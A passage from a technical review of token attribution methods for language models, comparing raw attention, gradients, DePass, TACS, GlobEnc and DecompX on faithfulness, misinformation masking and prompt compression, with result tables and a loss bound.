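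When the attention pattern was held fixed during the test, several gradient methods had higher sufficiency than raw attention, by about 0.01 on average. Huang and Chan take this as a sign that some tokens with large attention weights contribute little content, as expected from the work on attention sinks. The difference is small, and contribution vectors should do best in this version of the test, so their absence from the comparison matters most here.

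### Using the scores to change the input

Some experiments test token scores by using them to change the prompt and observing the result. In Hong and colleagues' misinformation test, the prompt contains a false statement before the question. DePass masked the tokens that the untruthful content came from, while TACS masked the same number of tokens but chose those whose own hidden states looked untruthful.

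CounterFact asks for a known fact, and TruthfulQA offers a choice between one correct and one incorrect answer. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Model | CounterFact, no masking | TACS | DePass | TruthfulQA, no masking | TACS | DePass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10.2 | 25.7 | 43.1 | 33.1 | 43.6 | 46.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4.9 | 13.1 | 34.9 | 38.9 | 49.3 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3 | 16.0 | 59.2 | 70.3 | 71.5 | 76.6 |
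| Llama-3.1-70B | 9.5 | 33.3 | 55.6 | 65.6 | 74.5 | 76.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 3.5 | 17.8 | 43.3 | 46.1 | 60.1 | 51.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | 6.5 | 23.9 | 29.7 | 47.3 | 68.4 | 64.9 |

DePass has a large lead on CounterFact, where it brought Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy almost back to the 60.6% that the model reached without the false statement. On TruthfulQA, its gains over TACS were only 2 to 5 points for the Llama models, and TACS did better on both Qwen2 models, by 8.2 points on the smaller one and 3.6 on the larger. After either kind of masking, Llama-2-7B still scored below the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

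The comparison is good evidence that tracing content to its source can help, because both methods used the same probes. It doesn't show that contribution vectors are necessary, because it left out attention weights and gradients, which could also trace a hidden state back to earlier tokens.

Hong and colleagues also used DePass to rank attention heads and neurons in Llama-2-7b-chat. Switching off the components ranked highest by DePass reduced accuracy more than switching off those ranked highest by the length of their output vectors or by a gradient-based estimate. This agrees with the results for tokens on BERT, where a score that accounts for direction did better than length alone.

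#### Shortening prompts

Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues (2025), in *FRUGALPROMPT*, used GlobEnc and DecompX to shorten prompts for Llama-3. A BERT model scores the tokens, a program deletes the lowest-scored ones, and Llama receives what remains. The researchers compared this with two existing compression programs. LLMLingua-2 learned from examples that GPT-4 had shortened, and Selective Context removes words that a language model finds easy to predict. These are the results for Llama-3 8B with 60% of the tokens left:

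| Method | Classification | Question answering | Mathematical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 0.949 | 0.813 | 0.786 |
| GlobEnc | 0.942 | 0.754 | 0.243 |
| DecompX | 0.900 | 0.681 | 0.425 |
| LLMLingua-2 | 0.910 | 0.710 | 0.450 |
| Selective Context | 0.901 | 0.720 | 0.270 |

GlobEnc beat DecompX on classification and question answering, and DecompX did better on mathematics. The order was the same for Llama-3 70B. This reverses the AOPC results on two of the three tasks but doesn't contradict them, because AOPC measured how well the scores described BERT's own predictions, whereas here a different model has to use the text that BERT's scores selected.

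The sign of the scores may also affect the results. DecompX ranks tokens that count against BERT's predicted label last, so shortening a prompt with it removes them first. GlobEnc's scores have no signs, and it may keep those tokens because their vectors are long. Ranking tokens by the absolute value of their DecompX scores would test whether the sign matters.

Raiyan and colleagues support the method with a bound on how much harm the deletions can do. If a program deletes a set $D$ of $q$ tokens with scores $s_i$, then

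$$\text{increase in loss} \;\le\; C\sum_{i \in D} s_i + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,q(q-1)$$

where $C$ and $\gamma$ are constants for the task. The first term covers the harm from losing each token separately, and deleting the lowest-scored tokens keeps it as small as possible. The second term covers interactions between deleted tokens and grows with the square of their number. It could explain why mathematics suffers so much, since removing two numbers from a problem can do far more damage than removing either one.

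The bound depends on the assumption that a token's score sets an upper limit on the harm from deleting that token alone. Raiyan and colleagues cite the faithfulness tests of GlobEnc and DecompX in support, but those tests used BERT, not Llama. The assumption also fits signed scores poorly, because a negative score would mean that deleting the token must improve the result.

They chose these two methods over raw attention because of earlier findings, and their main results for Llama-3 don't include raw attention. BERT's attention weights might therefore have selected equally useful tokens. Only the shortened prompt's performance matters for this purpose, so a user could easily find out by testing prompts shortened each way.

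### When raw attention is enough

Raw attention is sufficient for questions about the attention weights themselves, because a heatmap displays them directly. For instance, a heatmap can show whether a mask hides later tokens, or which heads put most of their weight on the start token.

It can also quickly pick out tokens or passages for someone to examine. The results on film reviews, on SQuAD and with Llama-3.1-70B support this use, and the scores take almost no compute. Because the result on BoolQ was near random, a user should first check the ranking against random tokens, on the same model and the same kind of text, and should leave special tokens out of the ranking. The user should also check the choice of layer, since the good result on SQuAD came from attention averaged over the whole model and the poor one on BoolQ came from the last layer.

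Raw attention isn't enough to explain why a model preferred one answer to another, because the weights are the same for every possible answer. It also can't show that a word counted against the prediction, or what share of a logit a token supplied. Someone who has to justify an individual decision, such as a moderator explaining why a classifier marked a post as hateful, usually needs at least one of these. A high AOPC would not make attention suitable for this, since AOPC only measures whether the important tokens rank near the top.
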